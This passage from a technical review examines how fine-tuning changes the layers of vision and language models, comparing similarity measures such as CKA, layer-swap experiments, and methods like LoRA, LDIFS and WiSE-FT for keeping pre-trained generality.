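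To try something closer to ordinary language, Jain and colleagues trained models to write short children's stories with or without a plot twist, then fine-tuned them to leave twists out. One method, combining data filtering with randomisation, reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a control model that had never trained on twists. After 30 steps of training to bring twists back, the share was 44% or 56%, depending on the earlier learning rate, against 31% for the control. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from about 16 stories, and the difference is only a few stories. The training loss is stronger evidence, because in the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

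## Which layers change, and how similarity scores show it

A head swap tests only the final features, which the head receives. Fine-tuning also changes earlier layers. To measure those changes, researchers run the same inputs through the original and fine-tuned networks and compare the features at each layer.

### Four measures of change

For a single input, let z₀ be the original feature vector at some layer and z₁ the fine-tuned one. Kumar and colleagues looked for distortion using the Euclidean distance, ‖z₁ − z₀‖, which reflects changes in both length and direction. The cosine similarity, z₀ · z₁ / (‖z₀‖ ‖z₁‖), depends only on the angle between the vectors.

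Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares how the inputs relate to one another. First subtract the average feature vector from each set. Then write the results for n inputs as the rows of two matrices, X for the original features and Y for the fine-tuned ones. The table K = XXᵀ holds the dot product of every pair of inputs in the original feature space, and L = YYᵀ holds the same for the fine-tuned one. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables:

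CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

Rotating or mirroring the whole feature space doesn't change CKA, because every dot product stays the same. Scaling all the vectors by the same factor doesn't change it either, because the factor cancels between the numerator and denominator. Shifting all the vectors by the same amount has no effect because subtracting the mean removes the shift. CKA does change when some directions stretch more than others.

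The Procrustes distance is unaffected by the same changes. It is the gap ‖X − YR‖ that remains after scaling each centred matrix so that its squared entries sum to 1, then applying the rotation or reflection R that brings Y closest to X. It ranges from 0 to √2, or about 1.41.

Four images with two features each can show how the measures differ. The two cat images have features (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the two dog images have (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The first feature separates cats from dogs, and the second separates long-haired from short-haired animals. The original head classifies an image as a cat when the first feature is positive.

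| Change to the features | Average distance | Average cosine | CKA | Procrustes distance | Accuracy of original head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 90° | 3.16 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Double every number | 2.24 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Add 3 to the first number | 3.00 | 0.32 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Set the second number to 0 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 100% |
| Divide the first number by 4 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 100% |

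The rotation makes the swapped head fail but leaves CKA at exactly 1. Setting the second number to zero removes all information about hair length but lowers CKA only to 0.97, because CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance, and hair length varies less than species does. Dividing the first number by 4 removes no information but lowers CKA to 0.47. We therefore can't determine from a high or low CKA score alone what information a classifier could still get from the features.

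### Comparing one layer with another

Similarity scores usually show the largest change near the output. In *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, Goerttler and Obermayer (2022) found the most significant change in the head, even when training could update every weight. They also found that networks unlearn pre-trained structure they cannot use. They cite results from few-shot learning, where a model adapts to a handful of examples, in which changing the early layers helped, especially when the new data came from a different domain. These results count against the common practice of freezing early layers because they change little.

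*Unveiling the Dynamics of Transfer Learning Representations* later objected to this use of the scores, arguing that one should not interpret a similarity score's value directly or compare layers by how similar each is to its starting state. The hair-length example suggests one reason. When a feature disappears, the drop in CKA depends on how much of the layer's variance that feature carried, and layers distribute their variance differently. Changes also accumulate from layer to layer. Layer 8's features can change while its own weights stay the same, because it receives its input from layer 7.

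The paper instead compares each score with scores from similar problems. The researchers randomised a dataset to varying degrees, from the original to fully random, and used the results as a scale. When a dataset had no meaningful hierarchical structure, smaller networks tended to unlearn their pre-training, while larger ones kept using it.

### Early layers that CKA misses

A layer's invariances are the changes to an input that barely affect the layer's output. Merlin, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers*, tested whether a fine-tuned network keeps the invariances of the original. For each of 500 images, they searched for an altered image that produced nearly the same output at a given layer of the original network. They then ran both sets of images through the fine-tuned network and computed the CKA between the two sets of features at the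 same layer. A score near 1 means that the fine-tuned layer also represents the altered images much like the unaltered ones.

They define "forgetting" as 1 minus this score. Swapping the two networks in this definition gives "learning", which is high when the fine-tuned layer has invariances that the original lacked. Ordinary CKA gives the same value in both directions, so it cannot distinguish forgetting from learning.

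Merlin and colleagues took a 12-layer Vision Transformer pre-trained to classify ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When the new task was also classification, CKA showed almost no change in the early layers and more in the later ones. Forgetting and learning, however, were moderate in the first layers, lowest around layer 5, and only slightly higher at the end than at the beginning. The researchers suggest that the first layers adapt to the new kind of image. When the new task was to reconstruct the image, learning was higher in every layer and forgetting began to rise earlier, from layer 3.

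The two measures can rank networks in opposite orders. For CIFAR-10 classification, a network pre-trained on ImageNet had less forgetting and learning in its upper layers than one pre-trained on CIFAR-100, but its CKA changed more.

The altered images are artificial, and a network may never receive similar ones in use. The search for each image also stops after 50 steps, so the score depends partly on how close a match the search finds. The results show that fine-tuning changes how early layers respond to unusual inputs, but these layers may still process ordinary images much as before.

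Merlin and colleagues also looked for invariances that had moved to another layer. Layers 6 to 12 of the original network matched layers 4 to 8 of the fine-tuned classifier slightly better than they matched their counterparts. The researchers suggest that this compression frees the later layers to learn something new, but the improvements were at most 0.06 on a scale that ends at 1, so the evidence for any movement is weak. The analysis also compares scores across layers, which Merlin and colleagues defend by noting that CKA is normalised for scale. That corrects for layers of different sizes, but not for differences in how layers distribute their variance.

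The results also depend on when they are measured. Forgetting in the later layers peaked early in fine-tuning and then fell, while accuracy on normal test images kept rising. Accuracy on heavily corrupted images also peaked early, so comparing networks only at the end of training would miss when the network was most robust.

### Do later layers change more for reasons of their own?

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, measured how much layers at different depths changed in 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 language models with 110 million to 6.9 billion weights. Most of the models are transformers, but Mamba (a state-space model) and RWKV (a recurrent network) are also included. The training objectives included predicting missing or following words, and giving similar vectors to two versions of the same sentence. Every run used either the model's pre-trained head or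 no head, so errors from a randomly initialised head cannot explain the results.

Billa gave each model 290 short texts before and after fine-tuning, compared the features at seven depths, and fitted a straight line to the amount of change against depth. A positive slope means features change more in layers closer to the output. In the main experiments without the control described below, the slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs, under both CKA and Procrustes distance. It was usually steeper for objectives further from pre-training, as judged by the gradients they produced before fine-tuning.

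The simplest explanation is that later layers are closer to the loss and receive larger updates. To test it, Billa rescaled the update after each training step so that

‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ = 0.001

for every layer, where W is the layer's weights and ΔW their change. The direction of each update stayed the same. If larger updates were the whole explanation, the slope should disappear.

The table gives the Procrustes slopes for two of the objectives. SimCSE trains a model to match two slightly different encodings of the same sentence among encodings of other sentences. In a "sequential" block, the attention step feeds into the next step, while in a "parallel" block both steps read the same input.

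| Model | Block type | Word prediction, normal | Word prediction, equal updates | SimCSE, normal | SimCSE, equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.23 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.85 | −0.01 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.42 | −0.11 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.40 | −0.15 |

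Across all four objectives tested on these models, the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 cases with sequential blocks and 3 of 8 with parallel blocks, though one of those three was only 0.02. But block type does not explain the results for larger models. When Billa repeated the word-prediction test on them, the slope was 0.10 for OPT-1.3B and 0.27 for Pythia-1.4B, the reverse of the order in the small versions. Billa concludes that the pattern has several causes, whose importance depends on the model's architecture, objective and size.

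The control leaves both negative and positive slopes ambiguous. With SimCSE, the early layers of next-word prediction models normally receive almost no gradient. Enlarging their updates to the standard size mostly enlarges noise, as Billa notes, so a negative slope may come from the control itself. A positive slope may come from changes accumulating up the network. Even if every layer's weights change by the same proportion, the last layer's features are affected by the changes in all the layers below. Repeating the runs with random updates of the same size would show how much of the slope comes from accumulation alone.

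Models also differ in how concentrated the change is. By CKA, the last measured layer accounts for 37% of the total change in RoBERTa-base, 41% in BERT-base, 47% in Pythia-160m, 98% in GPT-2 medium and almost 100% in OPT-125m. The other layers of GPT-2 medium and OPT-125m may still have changed, because CKA is barely affected by changes in most coordinates if a few with very large values dominate a layer's variance.

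Fine-tuning may need to train the lower layers even when features change mostly near the output. In a separate test, Billa trained only the upper layers of BERT-base and Mamba and counted how many had to be trained to come within 5% of the loss from full fine-tuning. For word prediction, Mamba needed only the top 2 of its 24 layers, while BERT needed the top 6 of 12. For SimCSE, both models needed every layer, even though BERT's features change much more near the output than in the lower layers under that objective.

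### Exchanging the upper layers

Similarity scores measure how much two networks differ, but not whether the difference affects their predictions. Swapping groups of layers between the networks tests this, much as a head swap does for the head.

*The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) divides a network into an "extractor" and a "tunnel". The tunnel begins at the first layer where a linear probe reaches 95% (or in some tests 98%) of the network's final accuracy. In VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, the tunnel begins at layer 7 when the network is trained on CIFAR-10. The remaining layers hardly improve the probe's accuracy, but they compress the features until the number of directions with appreciable variance is close to the number of classes. Probes for CIFAR-100 images, which the network was not trained on, become less accurate deeper in the tunnel.

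The researchers trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, with a separate head for each task. They saved the extractor and tunnel after each task and tried all four combinations.

| Extractor saved after | Tunnel saved after | First task (%) | Second task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | Task 1 | 92.0 | 56.8 |
| Task 1 | Task 2 | 92.5 | 58.0 |
| Task 2 | Task 2 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
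| Task 2 | Task 1 | 50.7 | 93.7 |

Exchanging the tunnels changed accuracy by little more than a point, while exchanging the extractors lowered it by 36 to 42 points. In this network, the forgetting came from the lower layers. The tunnel's training still mattered, because accuracy fell sharply when Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel layers of a trained VGG-19 to their initial random weights.

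The extractor also retained information that was harder to recover after the tunnel. A new head for the first task reached 56.1% on top of the second task's extractor and the first task's tunnel, while a probe attached directly to that extractor reached 74.4%. Linear probes on the last layer, the usual test for forgetting, can therefore miss much of what a network still represents in earlier layers.

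The tunnels were not interchangeable when the tasks had different numbers of classes. When a network was trained on a seven-class task and then a three-class task, the tunnel from the second task worked badly on the first, while the tunnel from the first task worked on both. This is consistent with compression, since a tunnel that keeps only enough directions for three classes discards some that seven classes need.

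### A replication with the opposite result

In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) repeated the exchange with a different network and larger tasks. They trained a ResNet-18 on 50 ImageNet classes and then on 50 others, at two image sizes.

| Extractor saved after | Tunnel saved after | 32 pixels: first task (%) | 32 pixels: second task (%) | 224 pixels: first task (%) | 224 pixels: second task (%) |
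|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | Task 1 | 64.0 | 21.2 | 74.4 | 23.2 |
| Task 1 | Task 2 | 37.6 | 35.6 | 54.3 | 35.7 |
| Task 2 | Task 2 | 20.4 | 68.2 | 20.4 | 78.0 |
| Task 2 | Task 1 | 29.8 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 46.1 |

Pairing one task's extractor with the other task's tunnel lowered accuracy on the extractor's task by 20 to 44 points. Both tasks had 50 classes, so a difference in class count cannot explain the drop. Harun and colleagues conclude that the upper layers had learned something essential to each task.

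The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Masarczyk and colleagues | Harun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | VGG-19, without skip connections | ResNet-18, with skip connections |
| Images | CIFAR-10, 32 pixels wide | ImageNet-100, 32 or 224 pixels wide |
| Classes per task | 5 | 50 |
| Layers exchanged | Roughly the upper half | The last 3 or 4 before the head |
| Optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | AdamW |

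Harun and colleagues found large accuracy losses at 32 pixels too, so image size alone does not explain the conflict. The number of classes is a plausible cause. Separating 50 classes takes up to 49 directions, so two tunnels can differ in many more ways than with five classes. Batch normalisation may add to the losses in the ResNet. If its stored averages moved with the tunnel, they were computed from the other extractor's features, and recomputing them might recover some accuracy. Running the VGG-19 on the 50-class tasks, or the ResNet-18 on the five-class ones, would help separate these causes.

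The size of the network relative to its task also seems to matter. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu had earlier attributed forgetting on the same split of CIFAR-10 to the upper layers. Masarczyk and colleagues point out that the earlier study used a VGG-13 a quarter of the usual width, and that their own exchanges gave different results at different widths.

Harun and colleagues also restored more first-task accuracy with the old tunnel in place than without it (51.4% against 45.6% at 32 pixels), the opposite of what Masarczyk and colleagues found. But Masarczyk and colleagues retrained only a linear classifier, whereas Harun and colleagues describe fine-tuning the extractor. If the extractor's weights changed, the figures from Harun and colleagues measure both what the layers had kept and how well they can relearn the task.

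The claim that upper layers are interchangeable therefore holds for some large networks on tasks with few classes, but not in general. The lower layers still matter despite the conflicting results. In the ResNet at 224 pixels, training on the second task lowered first-task accuracy from 74.4% to 20.4%, and putting the old tunnel back recovered only about one percentage point.

Harun and colleagues also tested how common tunnels are. For each network, they divided a probe's accuracy on unfamiliar data at the layer before the head by the best accuracy at any layer, so 100% means no tunnel. Averaged across eight unfamiliar datasets, this ratio was below 80% for 39 of their 64 networks and at least 95% for 4. Training on more classes, varying the images by cropping and flipping, and using higher resolution all weakened the tunnel. Among eight widely used backbones pre-trained on the full ImageNet,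 only the two ResNet-50s had tunnels, and these were weak. The upper layers of a well-trained backbone may therefore contribute more than those of a network trained on CIFAR-10.

Parts swapped between already trained networks have not adapted to each other. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, avoided this problem by training the combinations together. Some blocks of layers learned from clean images, while the others learned from images with a misleading clue, such as a small digit in the corner that usually indicated the class. No single block accounted for the drop in accuracy that the clue caused. Lower layers contributed to the drop mostly by representing the clue, and upper layers by losing the useful features. The blocks' separate contributions generally did not add up to the total, so scoring each layer separately would have missed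 how the layers interact.

### Putting original directions back

A finer kind of exchange replaces parts of each weight matrix. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term measures how much of the input lies along the direction v, multiplies that amount by the strength σ, and adds the result to the output along the direction u. Here u and v are the singular vectors, and the terms run from the largest σ to the smallest.

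In *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied BERT models fine-tuned on language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They replaced the models' leading singular vectors with those of the original BERT but kept the fine-tuned strengths. Performance hardly changed. Using random vectors or zeros instead reduced it substantially. Exchanging the 30 leading pairs of singular vectors between models fine-tuned on different tasks reduced performance only slightly. Yu and colleagues conclude that pre-training produces directions that many tasks can reuse, and that fine-tuning mostly adjusts how strongly the network uses them.

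Small updates can explain much of this stability. Yu and colleagues found that the fine-tuning updates were small compared with the original weights, and they name this as the main reason. Take a 2 × 2 matrix with 10 and 5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adding 0.5 in both empty places turns the leading direction by only 6 degrees. If the diagonal entries are 5.1 and 5, the same addition turns it by 42 degrees. A small update therefore leaves a direction in place if its strength is well separated from the next, regardless of the direction's function. When strengths are close, the singular vectors can rotate a long way even if the matrix changes little. Yu and colleagues also found some large updates that pointed along the original directions, which are better evidence of reuse.

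The comparison with random vectors is also harsher than it looks, because replacing a singular vector with a random one generally does damage beyond the direction replaced. Singular vectors are at right angles to one another, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a random replacement generally breaks this arrangement. A fairer control would rotate each vector by the same small angle as fine-tuning did, but in a random direction.

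In another control, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a small image model on CIFAR-10 with either the true labels or shuffled ones. The singular vectors moved much faster with shuffled labels. They take this as evidence that stability depends on a meaningful task. But shuffled labels are hard to fit, so the errors stay large for longer, and the vectors may move faster simply because the updates are larger.

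They also tried adapting a language model using only its original directions. In the last two blocks of DeBERTa-v3-base, they trained only a 300 × 300 table of coefficients for each selected matrix, which set how strongly the 300 leading directions acted and combined. With 0.2% of the model's weights trainable, the average score on eight language tasks was 86.7, against 88.3 for full fine-tuning. The model can evidently adapt well within these directions. In a smaller test, however, the leading, middle and trailing directions gave similar results, which suggests that the leading ones are not uniquely suited to new tasks.

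The result for BERT seems to conflict with the head swaps on RoBERTa-large, where O'Brien and colleagues found that a head fine-tuned to judge the relation between two sentences did no better than chance on the original backbone. But a head swap restores the whole original backbone, while a singular-vector swap leaves the lower-ranked terms as fine-tuning left them. Yu and colleagues found that the 30 leading terms made up only 10% to 15% of a matrix's total squared weight in the image networks they measured. The changes that a fine-tuned head depends on may lie mostly in the remaining terms, or in small differences that accumulate from layer to layer.

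## How much generality survives, and what preserves it

Comparing layers shows where fine-tuning has changed a backbone, but not whether the backbone is still useful for other tasks. That matters to someone who has fine-tuned CLIP on satellite photographs and wants to use the same backbone for traffic signs.

### Concept forgetting

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, use the term "concept forgetting" for a model's reduced ability to recognise things outside the fine-tuning task. Researchers can test an ImageNet classifier for catastrophic forgetting by running it on ImageNet again. CLIP has no single old task to go back to, so Mukhoti and colleagues test samples of its knowledge. They take a dataset D that played no part in fine-tuning, train one linear probe on the fine-tuned backbone f₁ and another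 on the original backbone f₀, and compare their accuracies:

Δ(D) = A(f₁, D) − A(f₀, D)

A negative value means concept forgetting, and a positive value means fine-tuning made the features more useful for D. The calculation is the same as for representation forgetting, except for the sign.

They preferred probes to CLIP's text-based head. Putting that head on a fine-tuned backbone is a head swap, so its accuracy can fall even when the features have only moved. The two measures can differ widely. After ordinary fine-tuning on EuroSAT, the text-based head lost 28.4 points on RESISC45, another satellite dataset, while a probe lost only 2.2. On CIFAR-100, the text-based head lost 24.6 points and the probe lost 9.8.

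Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ten datasets, one at a time, and averaged Δ over seven or eight of the others. Ordinary fine-tuning, with a head initialized from the class names, lowered the average every time, by 1 point (CIFAR-100) to 11 points (SVHN). LP-FT reduced the loss in all ten cases, but the loss after SVHN was still almost 9 points. Larger models lost less. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the average loss on five other datasets was 3.0 points for CLIP ViT-B/32 and 2.3 for the larger ViT-L/14.

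### Penalising changes in weights or features

One remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from its original state. L2-SP, an older method, penalises changes in the backbone's weights θ:

L = L_CE + λ ‖θ − θ₀‖²

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, θ₀ are the original weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Mukhoti and colleagues proposed LDIFS, which penalises changes in the features instead:

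L = L_CE + λ · (1/N) Σ ‖Φ_θ(x_i) − Φ_θ₀(x_i)‖²

The sum is over the N fine-tuning images. Φ concatenates the features from five depths of the network, each scaled to unit length, into a single vector of 192,000 numbers.

The table gives the average change in probe accuracy on the other datasets, in percentage points. Both penalised versions start from a probed head, as LP-FT does.

| Fine-tuning dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | LP-FT | L2-SP | LDIFS |
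|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | −1.6 | −0.6 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | −1.6 | −0.8 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | −1.0 | −0.1 | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| DTD | −3.0 | −1.8 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| EuroSAT | −5.7 | −3.8 | −0.9 | +1.3 |
| GTSRB | −5.9 | −0.9 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| MNIST | −8.8 | −6.0 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
| RESISC45 | −3.8 | −2.3 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| SVHN | −11.1 | −8.7 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| ImageNet | −1.3 | −0.9 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
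| Average | −4.4 | −2.6 | +0.3 | +0.9 |

Both penalties prevent most of the loss. LDIFS retains slightly more than L2-SP and has a clearer advantage on the fine-tuning tasks, where its average accuracy is 91.7%, compared with 90.7% for L2-SP and 91.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. The gap between the two penalties is larger on GTSRB, where LDIFS reached 97.8% and L2-SP only 95.0%.

The distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of how differently the networks behave. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and both start at 1. Changing them to 2 and 0.5 leaves every output the same, but the squared distance is 1.25. Changing only a, to 1.5, makes every output 50% larger, but the squared distance is 0.25. A penalty on weight distance therefore discourages some harmless changes more than harmful ones. In the EuroSAT runs, the weights moved further with LDIFS than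 with L2-SP, but the features stayed closer to the originals, even on CIFAR and traffic-sign images, although the LDIFS penalty used only satellite images.

The penalty has to cover the earlier layers too. When Mukhoti and colleagues penalised changes in the last layer alone, features in other layers drifted and probe accuracy on other datasets fell.

LDIFS also worked over a sequence of tasks. Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on SVHN, then CIFAR-10, then RESISC45, and compared LDIFS with retraining at each step on all the fine-tuning data so far. At the end, probe accuracy on SVHN was 96.7% with LDIFS and 97.0% with retraining. Retraining protected the old fine-tuning tasks but not the rest of what CLIP had learned. On six datasets outside the sequence, it lost 4.7 points relative to the best earlier backbone, while LDIFS gained 0.1.

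### Gains on other tasks

An average over several datasets can combine large losses with large gains. Ordinary fine-tuning on traffic signs lowered probe accuracy on seven datasets by an average of 9.1 points. Accuracy fell by almost 20 points on CIFAR-100 but rose from 65% to 82% on SVHN, a dataset of street-view house numbers. Many traffic signs carry printed numbers, so training on them probably taught the backbone to read digits in photographs, which the original backbone did poorly.

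How much of an existing ability survives fine-tuning (retention) is therefore a separate question from how much the new features help with a different task (transfer). The SVHN result is an example of transfer, and getting most of that gain requires training a new head. With the text-based head, the same fine-tuning added only 2.7 points on SVHN.

Protecting old features can limit transfer. With L2-SP and a probed head, the gain on SVHN after training on traffic signs shrank from 17 points to 8, while the other seven datasets changed by an average of +0.2 points. SVHN accounts for nearly all of the +1.2 for L2-SP in the GTSRB row of the table.

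Fine-tuning can also improve features for a whole domain. Mai and colleagues found that training on some classes of sketches helped separate the other classes. A developer who will only classify sketches benefits from this, even if the backbone gets worse at photographs. Whether a loss of generality matters depends on which tasks the developer expects to use the model for.

### Low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the form of the change instead of penalising its size. It freezes each selected weight matrix W₀, which has m rows and n columns, and learns an addition to it:

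W = W₀ + AB

A has m rows and r columns, B has r rows and n columns, and the rank r is small. For a 768 × 768 matrix with r = 8, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. The added matrix AB depends on at most eight directions in the layer's input and changes the output in at most eight directions.

In *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Xia (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at the same four learning rates. The 80 runs used CLIP ViT-B/32 and two datasets, EuroSAT and Oxford-IIIT Pets. Before fine-tuning, the model's zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 60.2%. After fine-tuning on EuroSAT, accuracy averaged 45.1% with LoRA and 11.3% with full fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on Pets, the averages were 58.0% and 8.5%.

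Some LoRA models retained a lot because they had barely learned the new task. At the lowest learning rate, LoRA reached only 19.1% accuracy on Pets. At the highest, it reached 91.9% and kept 51.9% on CIFAR-100, while the best full fine-tuning runs on Pets reached 91.2% and kept 5.0%. LoRA therefore still retains more when both methods learn the task.

LoRA and full fine-tuning also make updates of different sizes at the same learning rate, because LoRA's change to the weights is a product of two matrices, one of which normally starts at zero. A second study, *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026), instead gave each method the learning rate that did best on validation images. In the next table, "Retained" is the percentage of the original zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 that remained after fine-tuning.

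| Fine-tuning dataset | Full: task accuracy (%) | Full: retained (%) | LoRA: task accuracy (%) | LoRA: retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 97.2 | 41.2 | 95.2 | 86.4 |
| Pets | 88.3 | 21.8 | 89.9 | 97.7 |
| DTD | 71.8 | 21.4 | 71.2 | 85.0 |
| GTSRB | 94.6 | 7.0 | 80.8 | 67.2 |

On Pets and DTD, LoRA preserved far more generality with about the same task accuracy. It also preserved more on GTSRB, but its accuracy at recognising traffic signs was almost 14 points lower. CLIP's original features suit traffic signs less well, and LoRA may not have changed them enough in these short runs.

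### Choosing the directions of the update

Ordinary LoRA starts in arbitrary directions, but two variants take their starting directions from the singular value decomposition of the pre-trained weights W₀. PiSSA trains the strongest components so that the model adapts quickly, while MiLoRA trains the weakest, on the theory that pre-training made little use of them.

In *Least but not Last*, Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026) tested the range in between. They took a Vision Transformer pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned groups of 32 of its 768 components on Caltech101, a collection of object photographs. Accuracy on the new task levelled off at about the same maximum whichever group they fine-tuned. Forgetting was greatest for groups at the two ends of the range and least for those in the middle.

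MiLoRA's poor result is surprising, because removing weak components from the original network did less damage than removing strong ones. Quercia and colleagues found that training the weakest components also changed the strongest one, which was supposed to stay frozen. LoRA starts in the chosen directions but isn't constrained to stay in them. The weakest components may be especially likely to change direction because they are small. Adding a perpendicular step of 0.1 to a vector of length 0.1 turns it by 45 degrees, while the same step turns a vector of length 10 by less than one degree.

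A stricter method would prevent updates from leaving the original directions at all. Wang, Gu and Huang (2026), in *VeFA*, aim to do this by rescaling each feature that enters a layer and keeping the layer's weights frozen:

W = W₀(I + Λ)

Λ is a diagonal matrix with one learned number per input feature. The new matrix can only produce outputs that W₀ could already produce from some input. LoRA, by contrast, can add "intruder dimensions", which are output directions almost entirely outside the main ones of W₀. Wang and colleagues report that VeFA performed comparably to LoRA on image and language tasks and consistently forgot less.

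This guarantee is limited. Most weight matrices have full rank, so a square one can produce outputs in every direction. The constraint therefore excludes something only if one treats the weakest directions as absent, as Wang and colleagues do. Staying within the original directions also doesn't guarantee that the layer keeps using a feature. If the learned number for a feature is −1, the layer ignores that feature completely, without any intruder dimension.

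### Which drift predicts the loss

Testing retention normally requires labelled images from other tasks. Xia's second study looked for a warning sign that needs only a few hundred unlabelled images from the fine-tuning task. The original hypothesis concerned attention. In each layer, the class token distributes its attention over the 49 patches of the image, and the entropy

H = −Σ a_j ln a_j

measures how widely it does so, where a_j is the share that goes to patch j. Entropy is 3.89 when every patch gets the same share and 0 when one patch gets everything. Xia expected attention to narrow as the model forgot.

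The table shows how well five signals ranked the fine-tuned models by retained CIFAR-100 accuracy. A negative rank correlation means models with a higher value of the signal tended to retain less of it. Each column covers 48 runs. Xia added DTD and GTSRB only after settling the analysis on the first two datasets.

| Signal | EuroSAT and Pets | DTD and GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| CKA with the original features | 0.960 | 0.952 |
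| Change in the output vectors (1 − cosine) | −0.919 | −0.945 |
| Relative change in weights | −0.84 | −0.88 |
| Change in attention entropy, ignoring its sign | −0.84 | −0.73 |
| Change in attention entropy | 0.361 | 0.311 |

Whether attention broadened or narrowed depended mostly on the task. It tended to broaden for satellite images and textures, where the evidence covers the whole picture, and to narrow for pets and traffic signs. Two models can therefore have the same change in attention but retain very different amounts of generality. On EuroSAT, full fine-tuning raised attention entropy by 0.99% and LoRA raised it by 0.98%, but full fine-tuning retained 41% of CIFAR-100 accuracy and LoRA retained 86%.

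These results favour measuring drift in the features, which the text-based head takes as input, but they don't show that CKA is the best way to measure it. Each column covers only 16 combinations of dataset, method and learning rate, too few to tell whether CKA is a better measure than the change in output vectors or weights. Higher learning rates also increase every kind of change, which inflates all the correlations. Within a single dataset and method, CKA's average correlation was 0.79.

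The size of the weight change is not a reliable guide to how much generality survives. The clearest evidence comes from training only the last block. At a high learning rate, this changed the encoder's weights more than full fine-tuning did at a lower rate, yet it retained 84% of CIFAR-100 accuracy, compared with 22% for full fine-tuning. Where the weights change also matters, because changes in early layers affect every layer above them.

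Rotating the features would leave CKA at 1 and still break the text-based head, so CKA's success in predicting retention is an empirical finding about these runs. The models whose features moved furthest must also have changed how images relate to one another. CKA after one epoch predicted final retention about as well as CKA at the end of training, so it can be used to discard bad runs early. It was less useful for choosing among good runs. Of the EuroSAT runs within two points of the best validation accuracy, the one with the highest CKA retained 50%, compared with 41% for a random choice.

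CKA did much worse on a related problem. Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026), in *To Align or Not To Align*, averaged the weights of pairs of models fine-tuned on different tasks and measured how much accuracy survived. Across 392 pairs, surviving accuracy had a correlation of only 0.25 with CKA, compared with 0.70 for a score based on how much each image's ten nearest neighbours overlap between the two models.

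### Classification training and image-text retrieval

CLIP learned to match images with text, and training it to classify can weaken that ability. Gröger and colleagues compared open versions of CLIP at three sizes with copies fine-tuned to classify ImageNet-12K, a version of ImageNet with about 12,000 classes. They connected each frozen image encoder to separate language models through a small trained adapter, then measured how often the system ranked a correct caption first for photographs from Flickr30k.

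| Image encoder | Before classification training (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 39.6 | 31.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 57.9 | 54.8 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 62.8 | 61.0 |

The features themselves had become less suitable for matching with language. A loss of alignment with CLIP's own text encoder cannot explain the drop, because the adapter was trained after the encoder had changed. Training on class labels does not require a network to distinguish two photographs of the same kind of dog, even if one dog is asleep and the other is catching a ball, but a caption may depend on that difference.

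The drop shrank from 7.7 points in the smallest model to 1.8 in the largest. Mukhoti and colleagues also found smaller losses in larger models.

### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

WiSE-FT, which Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2022, reduces forgetting after fine-tuning has finished. It averages the original weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

θ = αθ₀ + (1 − α)θ₁

For a single linear layer, the averaged weights produce exactly the average of the two sets of features, but this is not generally true of a deep network. In the example with two multipliers, the settings (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both leave the input unchanged, but their average, (1.5, 0.75), multiplies it by 1.125. Averaging works in practice because fine-tuning starts from the original weights and usually stays fairly close to them.

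Mukhoti and colleagues applied WiSE-FT to their models, choosing α for accuracy on the fine-tuning task. After ordinary fine-tuning on EuroSAT, WiSE-FT reduced the average accuracy loss on five other datasets from 5.6 points to 1.2. After SVHN, it reduced the loss only from 11.0 points to 7.2, probably because the original weights are so poor at reading house numbers that the best average included little of them. Averaging also helped models trained with LDIFS, raising their average gain after EuroSAT from 1.2 points to 2.0.

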